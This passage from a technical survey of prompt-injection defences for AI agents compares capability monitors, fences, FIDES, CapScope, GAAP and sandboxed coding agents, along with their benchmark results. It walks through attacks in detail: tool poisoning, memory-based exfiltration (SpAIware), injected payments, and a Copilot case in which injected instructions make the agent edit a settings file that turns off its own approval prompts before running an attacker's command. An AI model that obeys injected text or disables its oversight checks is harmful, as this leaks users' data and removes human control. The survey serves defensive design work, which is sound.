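| Late Fence | Read the email, read a secret, lock | The secret and anything already in memory |
| Middle Fence | Read the email, lock, read a secret | Anything already in memory |
| Early Fence | Lock, then read the email | Nothing, because the monitor denies it |

Under Middle Fence, the agent locks before it reads the secret, but agents often begin with private data. The software loads Alice's account number from her profile before the assistant opens any mail, so Middle Fence would not protect the number.

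The idea of a fence comes from processor security. Processors save time by running instructions before it is clear whether they are needed, and attacks such as Spectre use this to extract secrets. Engineers can block such an attack by placing a fence just before the vulnerable instruction. In a prompt injection, the untrusted text supplies the call that leaks data, and the model may make that call at any point after reading the text. There is no single instruction to protect, so the fence has to be in place by the first untrusted read.

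Limits on the number of calls depend on order in the same way. Suppose the monitor allows one email per run, and the plan is to read a message and reply with Alice's calendar. An injection in the message can make the assistant email a password reset code to the attacker first. The monitor then blocks the legitimate reply because the allowance is used up. If the plan sends its email before reading anything, the allowance is already used up when the assistant reads the injection.

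The first untrusted read can happen before Alice types anything. In an attack called tool poisoning, a malicious MCP server hides instructions in the description of one of its tools, and the software loads tool descriptions into the context when the session begins. Withdrawing only the malicious server's tools would not be enough, because the hidden instructions can lead the model to misuse a trusted server's email tool. To cover this case, the monitor has to treat loading outside tool descriptions as an untrusted read.

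### Returning the tools

An assistant that runs all day needs its outbound tools back at some point. Returning them whenever the trusted user gives it new work is unsafe, because untrusted text it read earlier can still be in the context. In Dongol's Stale Loop, an agent repeatedly reads Alice's daily report, posts it to her private workspace, reads an email and shows it to her. The agent regains its sending tool with each new report and loses it with each email. On the second day, it regains the tool while the first day's email is still in the context. The model obeys that email and sends the new report to the attacker.

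The monitor withdrew the tool at the right moment, and a trusted event restored it. But a trusted message doesn't remove the untrusted text that came before it. A chat assistant that regained its outbound tools whenever its user typed something would have the same flaw.

In the corrected version, Session Loop, each cycle begins with a fresh session. The software empties the context before the monitor returns the tools. Dongol extends the fence theorem to such loops but adds the condition that the model can't obey injected text forever. Otherwise, the plan would never advance and there would be no matching reference run.

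### Which tools the fence must cover

Alice's monitor does not meet the first condition of the fence theorem. The theorem requires R to contain every tool that injected text can cause the agent to call, and a stranger's email can trigger write_note as easily as send_email. Justifying a fence that withdraws only outbound tools therefore requires a different argument.

Permission Probe, the case from the previous section in which an injection calls an internal tool that Alice may have switched off, suggests one. Its monitor never withdraws the tool after the untrusted read, but Dongol proves that the agent is still secure for every parser and every oracle, because outsiders can't see any of its calls. The leak in the previous section requires an attacker who can see refusals.

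A small change to the fence proof covers tools like this. In Dongol's model, an injected call puts nothing into the agent's memory, and a capability monitor does not change C when it decides on a request. An allowed call to a tool that outsiders can't observe therefore has no effect on the attacker's view, just like a denied call, and the reference agent can wait through it in the same way. For confidentiality, R needs to contain only the injectable tools whose use an attacker can observe, provided refusals stay hidden.

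This argument holds only if an injected call changes nothing the agent will use later. For write_note, that condition fails once the agent reads the note back.

Preventing unwanted actions means constraining more tool calls than preventing leaks does. In the follow-up paper, Dongol defines relative integrity as the requirement that the reference agent be able to produce, from the same trusted inputs, any sequence of actions an attacker can bring about. This covers calls to every tool, including those that outsiders can't see. Suppose Alice asks her agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, and the email also contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. An agent that obeys leaks nothing, but it takes an action the reference agent never takes.

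In a more costly example from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, a bill includes an instruction to pay the attacker as well. The payment reveals only what the attacker wrote, so the agent passes the test for leaks but fails the test for integrity. Dongol proves that a fence prevents both kinds of harm if R contains every injectable tool. Withdrawing only the outbound tools keeps the protection against leaks, but a stranger's email may still cause local actions, such as writing a note that Alice never asked for.

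### The assumption that memory breaks

The theorems apply to real software only if it meets seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What the software must ensure |
|---|---|
| Trusted execution | Trusted code runs the plan, so the model can't skip or alter steps |
| Complete mediation | Every tool call and untrusted read goes through the monitor, which decides one at a time |
| Mediated reads | Untrusted text enters the context only after the monitor allows the read |
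| Silent denials | Outsiders can't detect a refused call |
| Limited observation | Outsiders can't see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps |
| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model retains from untrusted text |
| Trusted channels | Outsiders can't write to the sources of trusted input |

Several of these conditions can be met with ordinary engineering. For example, AgentDojo's software checks every call before executing it, which establishes complete mediation and mediated reads. Others are easy to violate by accident. EchoLeak violated limited observation because showing the user an answer also loaded an external image. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers is not a trusted channel, even though it belongs to the user.

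Long-term memory breaks the assumption that each session starts fresh. Dongol illustrates this with SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT that Johann Rehberger published in 2024. A web page or document made ChatGPT save an instruction to its long-term memory. ChatGPT loaded that memory into every later conversation, where the instruction made it display an image whose address contained the user's messages.

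Dongol models the attack on an agent with a fence, meaning that a monitor withdraws the image tool whenever the agent reads a web page and returns it at the start of each session. In the first session, a hostile page makes the model save the instruction to memory, which the monitor allows because saving is a local action. When the next session starts, the software empties the context and the monitor returns the image tool. The software then loads the memory, which the monitor does not treat as an untrusted read. The context therefore contains the attacker's text while the image tool is in C, a combination that the proof of the fence theorem rules out. The model requests an image with Alice's new message in its address, and the monitor allows the request.

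The theorem applies again, whatever the memory contains, if the monitor treats loading the memory as an untrusted read and then withdraws both the image tool and the memory-writing tool. Alice's assistant would then lose its outbound tools every time it called read_note. The monitor could instead refuse memory writes after an untrusted read and keep trusting the memory. That option is outside Dongol's model, which takes the contents of memory as given and does not track which session wrote them.

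### Revocable permissions in coding agents

Measurements are available for two related designs, both in systems for coding agents. PORTICO withdraws a permission when the subtask that needed it ends, and CapScope never gives certain permissions to the agents likely to read hostile text. Neither system withdraws permissions in response to an untrusted read.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO as a remedy for permissions that outlast their purpose. A written contract for each task lists what the agent may use at the start, what it may request later and which events end each grant. In one example, an agent changing api.py also needs to edit serialization.py. It requests access, and the monitor checks the contract and issues a handle, a reference that works only for that file and that grant. The monitor cancels the handle when the tests pass. It runs the tests itself,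 so the agent can't prolong its access by reporting that the work is unfinished.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never cancelled them. Both versions completed all ten runs of one test. In every run, PORTICO blocked the agent's attempt to reuse an expired permission, while the other version allowed it. In six further cases, the model Qwen3-Coder 30B received a hostile instruction to reuse an expired permission to write a file, alter version-control data or contact an outside server. The expired permission worked in none of the six cases under PORTICO and in all six without cancellation. These results mostly confirm that PORTICO works as designed, since a system that never cancels permissions will continue to accept them.

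The completion rates are better evidence of whether the design is practical. On a set of coding tasks that often needed files outside the starting permissions, agents succeeded 21% of the time when they could not request more access and 87% of the time with PORTICO's temporary grants. With a fixed list of allowed tools, they succeeded 97% of the time, but some of those runs went outside the task's permitted scope, which no PORTICO run did.

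Cancelling a permission does not remove anything from the model's context, so an agent under PORTICO may read hostile text, lose one permission and later receive another while the text is still there. This is the weakness of Stale Loop, although the contract limits what the attacker can reach.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a system that divides permissions among several agents. Before any agent reads the project's files, a separate model call predicts which permissions the task will need, using only the user's request and the file names. Trusted code then fixes those permissions as an upper limit, and a coordinating agent delegates the work. The agent that runs the tests can't edit source code, and the agent that edits source code gets that permission from the coordinator. If the test output contains hostile instructions to change a security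 key, the agent that reads them can't make the change.

Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small repair tasks, with hostile instructions in five kinds of place, such as documentation, code comments and test output. They ran each of four permission schemes 75 times with the model qwen3.5-flash:

| Permission scheme | Injected action carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
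| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The shared policy is the most useful comparison because it is also fixed before the agents read any hostile text. The repair needs source edits, so the policy has to allow them, even for the agent that reads the poisoned test output. Separating the agents reduced successful attacks from 33 to 3 without reducing the number of repairs.

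Most of the benefit came from blocking calls, since the model often followed the injected instructions. Under CapScope it proposed the injected action in 34 runs, and in 27 of those it tried more than once. Dongol's fixed schedule leaves out this kind of reaction to refusals. The retries also account for some of the extra time, because each refusal leads to another round of model output.

All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, an agent instruction file that the software loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues explain that injected text can influence how the coordinator describes a subtask, and therefore which permissions it passes on. The upper limit on permissions still holds, but the attacker has some influence over how they are distributed within it.

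The experiment measured unwanted actions, such as running a program or changing a file, but did not measure data theft. Bouras and colleagues state that CapScope does not protect confidentiality. An agent with permission to read one file and write another can copy a secret from the first to the second, and search commands such as grep can read files outside the agent's assigned folders.

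## Why restrict only the outbound tools

The capability monitor stops Alice's assistant from sending data out but still lets it save a note. A stricter monitor could withdraw every tool that changes anything. The case for withdrawing only the outbound tools runs as follows:

1. Data leaks only if someone outside the trust boundary can observe something that depends on it.
2. Only outbound tool calls give outsiders anything to observe.
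3. Many tasks that involve reading strangers' text end in a local result, such as a summary or a draft.
4. Withdrawing the outbound tools therefore prevents leaks, and it costs the user less than withdrawing every tool that acts.

### Whether only outbound calls leak data

A leak requires an outside observer, so the designer has to decide who counts as an outsider. A company that hosts the model on its own servers receives the whole context each time the software calls the model. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, treat the model's provider as an outsider. On that view, the assistant sends data out before it calls any tool, and withdrawing outbound tools doesn't prevent this leak. The argument for restricting only outbound tools therefore works for Alice only if she trusts the provider with her mail.

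Only outbound calls can be observed at the moment of the call, but a local write can create a way to send data out later. In its documentation for Claude Code, a programming agent, Anthropic warns that an agent with no limits on where it writes "could backdoor system resources to gain network access". For example, the agent could add a command to the shell profile, a script that runs whenever the user opens a terminal. The command would then run outside the monitor and could send files anywhere.

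*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computations that faces the same problem. Its agents may edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory, because a change to the shell profile or to the agent's own settings could alter what the agent is allowed to do. The argument therefore holds only if local writes cannot change the monitor, its settings, or programs that run outside it.

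### Eight tasks under four rules

The table below is a hypothetical illustration. Each task starts in a fresh session and requires the assistant to read at least one message from a stranger. Under the two middle rules, the monitor withdraws tools after the assistant reads such a message. Under the last rule, Alice approves every call, including the one that reads her mail.

| Task | Final step | No restriction | Outbound tools withdrawn | All writes withdrawn too | Every call approved |
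|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the inbox on screen | Answer to Alice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, 1 approval |
| Save the summary as a note | Local write | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, 2 approvals |
| Save a draft reply | Local write | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, 2 approvals |
| File an emailed invoice in a private folder | Local write | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, 2 approvals |
| Add an emailed date to a private calendar | Local write | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, 2 approvals |
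| Reply to the sender | Email | Yes | No | No | Yes, 2 approvals |
| Forward the invoice to an outside accountant | Email | Yes | No | No | Yes, 2 approvals |
| Look up a company that an email mentions | Web request | Yes | No | No | Yes, 2 approvals |
| **Tasks completed** | | **8** | **5** | **1** | **8, with 15 approvals** |

With no restriction, an email containing injected instructions could make the agent leak data during any of the eight tasks. Removing the outbound tools prevents this and leaves five tasks working. Removing the other write tools as well disables four of those five and prevents no further leaks, as long as the local results stay local.

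The counts depend on the mix of tasks. The outbound rule would hardly affect someone who mostly files invoices, but someone who answers customers all day would lose most of the assistant's value. For the two email tasks, the assistant can still save a draft for Alice to send, so the loss is smaller than it looks. Alice then has to check each draft before it leaves, and she could overlook something in one written under a stranger's influence.

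Asking Alice to approve every call keeps all eight tasks possible, but this works only if she reads each request properly. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that constant confirmations tire users until they approve harmful requests without thinking or abandon the system.

### FIDES: a rule about recipients

A monitor can also allow some sends after an untrusted read, if it knows who may see the data. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, does this with two policies, the integrity and confidentiality rules from the first section. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, name them "trusted action" (P-T) and "permitted flow" (P-F). In simplified notation:

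P-T: allow a call if integrity(ℓ) = T

P-F: allow send(R, d) if R ⊆ readers(d)

Here ℓ is the label of the context in which the model chose the call, d is the data the call would send, R is the set of recipients, and readers(d) is the set of people allowed to read d. A consequential tool that sends nothing out, such as one that deletes a file, must satisfy P-T. An outbound tool needs to satisfy only one of the two conditions. The assistant may therefore send Alice's data to someone new before it reads anything untrusted, because only she could have prompted the call. Once it has read untrusted content, it may send data only to people already allowed to read it.

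The emails to Alex from the first section show the difference from a blanket withdrawal. Priya sent Alex sales figures and Marco sent a question, so a reply based on both has the label {Alex}. Marco isn't in that set, and P-F forbids the reply. But suppose Priya had copied Marco on the sales figures. Microsoft works out this case too:

{Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}

The assistant may now reply to Marco without asking Alex, even though it has read untrusted mail. A monitor that removes the email tool after the first untrusted read would block both replies.

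In the illustration, P-F would restore the reply to the sender if the assistant had read only that sender's messages, whose label is {Alice, sender}. That makes six tasks out of eight. However, the software in the first section loads Alice's account number at the start of every session. The number's label is {Alice}, so the context's label becomes {Alice} and the assistant can't reply to anyone but Alice. The recipient rule is useful only if the software waits to load private data until a task needs it.

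P-F limits who receives data but not what the assistant tells them. An injected email could still make Alex's assistant send Priya a false message, as long as she is allowed to read everything in it. In their tests, Costa and colleagues also blocked messages with untrusted links, because links can leak data too. Their formal guarantee covers the data that the agent puts into a call, but not what an observer could infer from which calls the agent makes, as in the conditional newsletter request.

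### Sending text the model has not read

FIDES can keep the context trusted by hiding untrusted text from the model. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to forward the latest message from a supplier to her accountant. The software fetches the message, stores its text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model requests an email to the accountant with the variable's name as the body, and the software replaces the name with the text just before sending. The model chose the tool and the recipient without seeing anything the supplier wrote, so the call satisfies P-T.

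If Alice wants a summary forwarded instead, a second, "quarantined" model with no tools writes it, and its output goes into another variable. Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. A hostile email could still make the quarantined model write a misleading summary, but it couldn't change where the summary goes.

Hiding text from the main model is harder when the next step depends on that text. To book a meeting only if an email asks for one, the main model needs some information from the email. Costa and colleagues let the quarantined model answer yes or no, and a policy may accept that answer as safe to act on. A yes-or-no answer is too short to carry an instruction, although the sender can still influence which answer comes back. If the main model needs the full text, it can open the variable that holds it, but the context is then untrusted.

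Before each tool call, *RTBAS* uses a screening model to pick out the parts of the context that the call needs, and the software masks the rest. The masked text can't directly influence the call, so its labels don't apply to the call. Some calls need untrusted text. If a user asks the agent to find a cake recipe online and buy the ingredients, the shopping list has to come from the web page, so RTBAS asks the user to confirm the purchase.

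### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, is the usual test for these designs. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack. Each environment has ordinary user tasks and attacker goals. The attacker's instructions appear in data the tools return. Testers measure the attack success rate and the utility, which is the share of user tasks the agent completes.

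Costa and colleagues tested agents on 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. With GPT-4o and no policies, a basic agent carried out 152 attacks. FIDES with its policies switched off carried out 21, because the model could still open a variable and follow the instructions inside. With policies on, no attack succeeded against either agent.

That zero leaves out some cases that AgentDojo scores as successes. In one, the injection added a calendar event without guests, which the policies allowed because it revealed nothing to anyone. An outbound rule also lets through this kind of unwanted local write.

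To explain the effect on utility, Costa and colleagues sorted the tasks by whether they depend on data. In a data-independent task, the same tool calls work whatever the messages contain, although the quarantined model may have to process the text. In a data-dependent task, the agent must read the text to know what to do. The next table shows the share of data-independent tasks in each environment and the share of all tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

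| Environment | Data-independent tasks | Basic agent, no policies (GPT-4o) | Basic agent, policies on (GPT-4o) | FIDES, policies on (GPT-4o) | FIDES, policies on (o1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 95% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 90% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 56% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 57% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 54.3% |

The policies' effect on task completion varied widely between environments. In the travel environment, the basic agent completed no fewer tasks with the policies in place, since many of the tools could run in an untrusted context as long as no private data went to the wrong people. In Slack, the policies reduced the number of tasks it completed by more than three quarters. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent.

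With a perfect model, FIDES should complete every data-independent task. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's scores for banking and Slack were close to the share of tasks that are data-independent. The remaining gap in the other two environments came largely from the model's mistakes with variables. GPT-4o and o1 both date from 2024, so current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

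These figures reflect restrictions on more than outbound tools. Of the 27 tools that Costa and colleagues list with a policy, 22 required a trusted context, including the tools for creating a file and deleting an email. An outbound rule would have left those two available. But a blanket outbound rule would have blocked some messages that P-F allowed.

Kolluri and colleagues provide a better check on how many tasks end without any consequential action. Their basic agent needed human approval for every consequential call, including local changes. With the model o3-mini, it completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without needing approval, so about a quarter of the tasks required only reading and answering. Adding labels and policies raised the share to 35.5%, and FIDES reached 50.1%. PRUDENTIA, an extension of FIDES that tells the model the policies so it can plan around them, reached 59.1%. It is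 therefore fair to say that many AgentDojo tasks end in a local result, but not that most do.

The choice of policy can matter as much as the method of enforcing it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used the same monitor to enforce two policies, FIDES and one based on where each piece of data came from (its provenance). AgentDojo's own GPT-4o agent completed 33.2% of tasks under the FIDES policy and 62.5% under the provenance policy. Attack success rates were almost the same, at 0.6% and 0.9%.

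### Meta's wider rule

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, draws the line around more tools. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have at most two of them in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision by a human or another reliable check. The list resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, except that C also includes changing state. Read literally, the rule would forbid Alice's assistant from saving a note without supervision, because the assistant already reads strangers' mail and has access to her private data.

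Meta's examples are less strict. Its hypothetical Email-Bot may read both strangers' mail and the user's inbox if it sends new emails only to trusted recipients, or only after a human has checked the draft. Meta also describes an agent that browses the web and then makes a one-way switch, disabling communication when it accesses internal systems. Meta doesn't mention withdrawing local writes in either case. Its example travel assistant, by contrast, needs confirmation for any action, such as making a reservation.

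One reason to restrict every tool that changes state, rather than only the outbound ones, is to prevent harm that involves no leak, like the payment to the attacker in the previous section. The wider rule also protects against mistakes in classifying tools. Inviting a guest to a calendar event, saving a file to a shared folder and pushing code to a public repository are all writes, so a designer who withdraws every write doesn't have to work out who can see the result. The designer still has to identify read tools that can also send data out, such as fetch_url.

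Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes a version of FIDES that can nearly reverse the outbound rule. Its documentation describes an agent that handles bug reports in a public code project. Once the agent has read a stranger's report, the tool for editing files stops working, but the tool for posting public comments keeps working until private data enters the context. This makes sense for a code project because other people will run the edited file, while a comment made only of public text reveals nothing private.

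The toolkit treats the output of an unlabelled tool as untrusted and public, which Microsoft describes as secure by default. This helps protect integrity but not confidentiality. If a developer forgets to label a tool that returns customer records, the comment tool's limit would not stop an agent from posting them.

The main argument for the narrower rule is that it is enough to prevent leaks, as the variation on the fence theorem showed. Local mistakes are also easier to undo. Alice can delete a bad draft, but she can't recall an email. And if she has to approve every note, she will have less attention for the requests that matter. Meta cites a user blindly confirming a warning as one way its own rule can fail.

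Whether to restrict local writes as well as outbound tools depends on how the written data will be used. If only Alice will read a note, withdrawing the note tool takes away something useful to her without protecting anything. If software will execute a file, or a later session will load a note into its context, the write can influence actions that the monitor has not yet checked, so there is a stronger case for restricting writes too.

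### Protecting the secret itself

GAAP, a system by Stanley and colleagues, leaves the tools available and controls the private data instead. It keeps items such as a date of birth or a card number in a database that the model can't read. To check a user in for a flight, the model writes a short program that refers to the user's date of birth by name. GAAP analyses which items could reach each outside call and checks whether the user has allowed each item to go to that recipient. If the user hasn't decided, GAAP asks and normally remembers the answer.

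GAAP's protection doesn't depend on whether the agent has read untrusted text, because it is designed for the case where an attacker controls the model completely. Stanley and colleagues tested it with GPT-5 on 20 tasks and three attacks. One attack was an instruction to put the user's social security number wherever a phone number belonged. This was possible in only two tasks, but it defeated both model-based defences in the comparison, since the number looked harmless in an email. GAAP stopped all three attacks. It stopped this one because the label follows the item from the database, whatever the item looks like.

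On AgentDojo, the agent completed 64.6% of tasks with GAAP and 80.1% with no protection. Users also have to answer questions. Running the 20 tasks in sequence required 39 interactions, compared with 58 when GAAP discarded the answers after each task. If GAAP keeps the answers, though, an injection can trigger any disclosure that the user has already allowed. GAAP also doesn't protect integrity, so an attacker can still make the agent do things that reveal no private data.

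GAAP logs every disclosure, so if the agent writes a social security number to a file, GAAP marks what a later task reads from that file as containing the number. The mark records that the data is private, but not whether a stranger influenced it.

In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) both protect the data and control the agent's actions. When the agent reads an invoice, trusted software stores it and gives the model a reference ID and a short summary. The model can use the ID to ask for the invoice to be sent, but not to see its contents. A policy engine approves or denies that exact request. Approval produces a cryptographic code computed from the recipient, the session, the invoice version and other details, so changing the recipient afterwards makes the code invalid. Only a separate program, the executor, can replace the ID with the invoice and send it.

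If SecureClaw denies a request, it can suggest a safe alternative, such as saving a draft and asking for approval. The case for outbound restrictions relies on local results like this saved draft.

Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw with GPT-4o-mini. On AgentDojo, it reduced the attack success rate from 31.48% to 0.64%, or about four of 629 cases. Utility without attacks fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. On AgentLeak, a benchmark that also counts secrets passed between agents or saved in shared memory, the leak rate fell from 93.95% to 3.23%. Faramesh, another defence in the comparison, blocked every attack on a third benchmark but did no better than an unprotected agent on AgentLeak.

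A secret in Alice's own notes hasn't leaked under the definition used for her, because no outsider can see it. But any later session that reads the notes can see it, whereas SecureClaw would have stored only a reference there. The summaries are the weak point, because each can include up to eight fields of up to 512 characters. The software replaces identifiers such as account numbers, but a field still has enough room for a sensitive sentence.

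### Coding agents with the network off

Programming agents are the most widely used example of allowing local writes while restricting outbound calls. They run inside a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on the agent and on every program it starts. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the default settings for Codex as of June 2026. Codex could read and edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking. Network access was off, and Codex had to ask before using the network or editing files outside that folder.

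Codex's network is off from the start, so the sandbox doesn't have to detect when the agent reads untrusted content. In Dongol's terms, this is an Early Fence. It suits programming because editing and testing code are mostly local work. Installing libraries usually needs network access, so the cloud version of Codex allows it during a set-up phase before the agent starts. Any secrets in the environment are available during set-up, but the software removes them before the agent runs.

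Codex also searches an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains, unless the user chooses live results or gives the agent full access. OpenAI presents this as a way to reduce exposure to prompt injection. It also removes one way to exfiltrate data, because an attacker's server receives no request.

Some folders inside the project remain read-only, including .git, which holds version-control data, and .codex, which holds the agent's settings. These exceptions address the danger that Anthropic and the developers of PegasusAI Studio identified, a local write that changes what the agent may do. OpenAI also lets users make files such as local secrets unreadable while keeping the rest of the project editable.

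Claude Code's sandbox filters network traffic instead of blocking all of it. According to Anthropic, the agent can by default write only in its working folder but can read most of the computer. Its network traffic goes through a program outside the sandbox that allows approved domains and asks the user about new ones. For its own staff, OpenAI similarly lets Codex reach expected destinations, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. As described earlier, an outsider may be able to receive data at an approved domain. This weakness matters more when the agent can read files far beyond the project.

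A single network setting treats every command alike. FLOWSH, a command shell that Kim and colleagues built for agents, instead tracks the data each command reads. If that data is allowed to go to the command's destination, the command takes effect immediately. Otherwise, the user must approve it. This would let an agent download a public library and edit private code in the same session.

Even with the network off, the agent's work can leave the computer later. The developer may push the code to a public repository or run it outside the sandbox with full network access.

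## Local writes that are not harmless

Alice's monitor lets her assistant save notes and drafts because a write inside the trust boundary shows an outsider nothing. That is true at the moment of the write, but the file can still cause harm afterwards, in four ways:

1. The write changes the agent's own permissions.
2. Another program later runs the file.
3. Another program later copies the file out, by syncing it, backing it up or publishing it.
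4. The agent later reads the file and trusts what it finds there.

The main risk with Alice's notes is that they will be wrongly trusted when read later, because their provenance has been lost. The other three dangers depend on what else runs on the computer. They affect coding agents most, because the files these agents write can include programs and settings.

### A settings file that turned off approval

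In 2025, GitHub Copilot could switch off its approval prompts by editing a file. Copilot's agent mode works inside Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. It asked the developer to confirm terminal commands, but it could edit files in the open project folder without asking. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* explains that these edits were saved to disk immediately, whereas many other editors show them to the developer first.

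One file in that folder held the project's editor settings, and one of the settings turned off every confirmation. The setting was experimental, but the ordinary release included it. The attack had four steps:

1. A stranger hides instructions in a source file, and the developer asks Copilot about the file.
2. Copilot adds the setting to the settings file, creating that file if necessary.
3. The setting takes effect immediately, so Copilot no longer asks before running commands.
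4. Copilot runs the stranger's command.

In the basic demonstration, the command only opened a calculator. In another, it downloaded malware and put the computer under the control of a remote server. Anyone with that control can copy whatever the developer can open, so the write exposed that data even though it disclosed none itself.

Embrace The Red reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft was already tracking it and released a patch in August. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security also reported the flaw, so it evidently wasn't hard to find. Microsoft's entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), has the number CVE-2025-53773 and a severity of 7.8 out of 10. It lists Visual Studio 2022 as the affected product, although the demonstrations used VS Code, a different editor.

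### Why withdrawing commands would not have helped

A designer might respond by withdrawing terminal commands once Copilot has read untrusted text. In *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, Dongol shows that this doesn't work. The formal model treats a command that needs approval as a refused command. In the notation of the capability monitor, the terminal is outside C, the set of tools the agent may use:

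| Request | Decision | Is the terminal in C afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the source file | Allowed | No |
| Run the stranger's command | Denied | No |
| Write the settings file | Allowed | Yes |
| Run the stranger's command | Allowed | Yes |

Under the capability monitor's rules, deciding on a request never changes C. Allowing the settings write breaks that rule because it puts the terminal back into C. The proof of the fence theorem then fails, since it requires that C contain no withdrawn tool while untrusted text is in the context.

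Dongol proves that either of two repairs works. In the first, the monitor withdraws both the command and the ability to write the settings file at the first untrusted read. It must also switch off automatic approval then, in case the agent's plan had switched it on earlier. In the second, the designer permanently denies the agent access to the settings, so that every command needs the user's approval.

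Microsoft's later changes come closer to keeping the settings out of the agent's reach. According to Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), released on 11 September, the agent now asks before it edits common system folders, files whose names begin with a dot, or anything outside the project folder. Developers must also turn on automatic approval of terminal commands themselves, in the chat window. Microsoft had found that users were enabling the setting that approves everything "without thinking deeply enough about the consequences", so it renamed the setting and made anyone who had turned it on do so again.

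Dongol's guarantee for this repair assumes that the user never approves the command. In VS Code the user can approve both the settings edit and the command, so the product's safety depends on what the user decides.

The designer also has to find every file that needs protection. Codex keeps its own settings folder read-only, but Embrace The Red found other risky files in VS Code projects, including one that defines tasks for the editor to run and one that lists the MCP servers an agent may use. Developers often use several agents in one project, and the agents' settings usually sit in the same folder. An agent that can't edit its own settings may still be able to add a command to another agent's list of approved commands.

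Version 1.104 also made VS Code load AGENTS.md into the agent's context by default, as guidance for its work. That file is in none of the three categories that need confirmation. If a stranger influences what the agent writes there, no permissions change, but the agent will read that text as instructions in later sessions.

### Files that other programs run

A coding agent's edits are input for other programs. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes how these edits pass into builds, tests and deployment. The survey ranks coding agents by autonomy, from L0 to L5, according to what a human still approves. At L2 the developer approves each set of edits. At L3 the agent also runs commands, and the developer approves some of them. At L4 the developer reviews only the finished result, such as a pull request, and by then a flaw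 may already have reached shared systems.

Suppose a coding agent with its network off follows instructions in a hostile bug report and edits a test. The sandbox allows the edit because it is a local write. Later, the developer runs the tests in an ordinary terminal outside the sandbox, where the edited test can read the developer's files and use the network. The monitor checked the write, but nothing checks what the test does when it runs. This is another confused deputy problem, because the test carries out a stranger's instructions with the developer's permissions.

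A build server can be a more valuable target than the developer's computer. It often holds the passwords for publishing software, and many projects have it run their tests automatically when someone opens a pull request. In those projects, the agent's edit runs before anyone has reviewed it.

A coding agent would be useless if it could not write to any file that might run, because writing such files is its job. Restricting the programs that run them is more practical. A sandbox does this for commands that the agent starts, but not for those that the developer or a build server starts later. Embrace The Red recommends that a human approve each file change, which would have stopped the Copilot attack if the developer had noticed the settings edit. Approval is less reliable against a small change in a long test file, and at L4 the developer no longer approves individual steps.

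### Files that other programs copy out

Many computers run programs that automatically copy files elsewhere. A sync program uploads whatever appears in a certain folder, and a publishing system may post every accepted change to a project on a public website. In both cases the agent's tool call is only a local write, and the data crosses the trust boundary later, in a transfer that the agent's monitor does not cover.

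Suppose Alice keeps her notes in a folder that she shares with a supplier. If a hostile email makes the assistant include her account number in a summary saved there, the sync program sends the number to the supplier. This helps the attacker if the supplier wrote the email, but not if it came from a stranger who has no access to the folder.

Copying can also spread a changed setting. VS Code has a setting that hides its AI features, and it copies the user's choice to their other devices unless they opt out. That setting is harmless, but the same mechanism could copy a harmful one to a computer where no agent has read anything hostile.

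Checking a folder's current members before a write doesn't prevent later disclosure, because Alice may share the folder with someone else next week. To prevent that, the software that shares the folder would need a record of which files hold private data. Backups are a separate problem, because deleting the original file usually leaves the backup copy in place.

### Poisoned Variable: a leak without an injected call

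In the cases so far, the injection reached the outside world through another program or a newly permitted command. In Dongol's Poisoned Variable, a case from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, the agent sends the secret by following its own plan. The plan is to read a secret, read a stranger's email and send the email's text back to the stranger. After the agent reads the untrusted email, the monitor withdraws the tool for fetching web pages but leaves the sending tool, because the plan needs it.

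The email contains a short program, which the model carries out. It makes no tool call. It only copies the secret into the variable that holds the email's text. With a secret of 4417, the agent's memory changes like this:

| Step | Secret | Email text | Sent to the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan reads the secret | 4417 | Empty | Nothing |
| The plan reads the email | 4417 | The stranger's words | Nothing |
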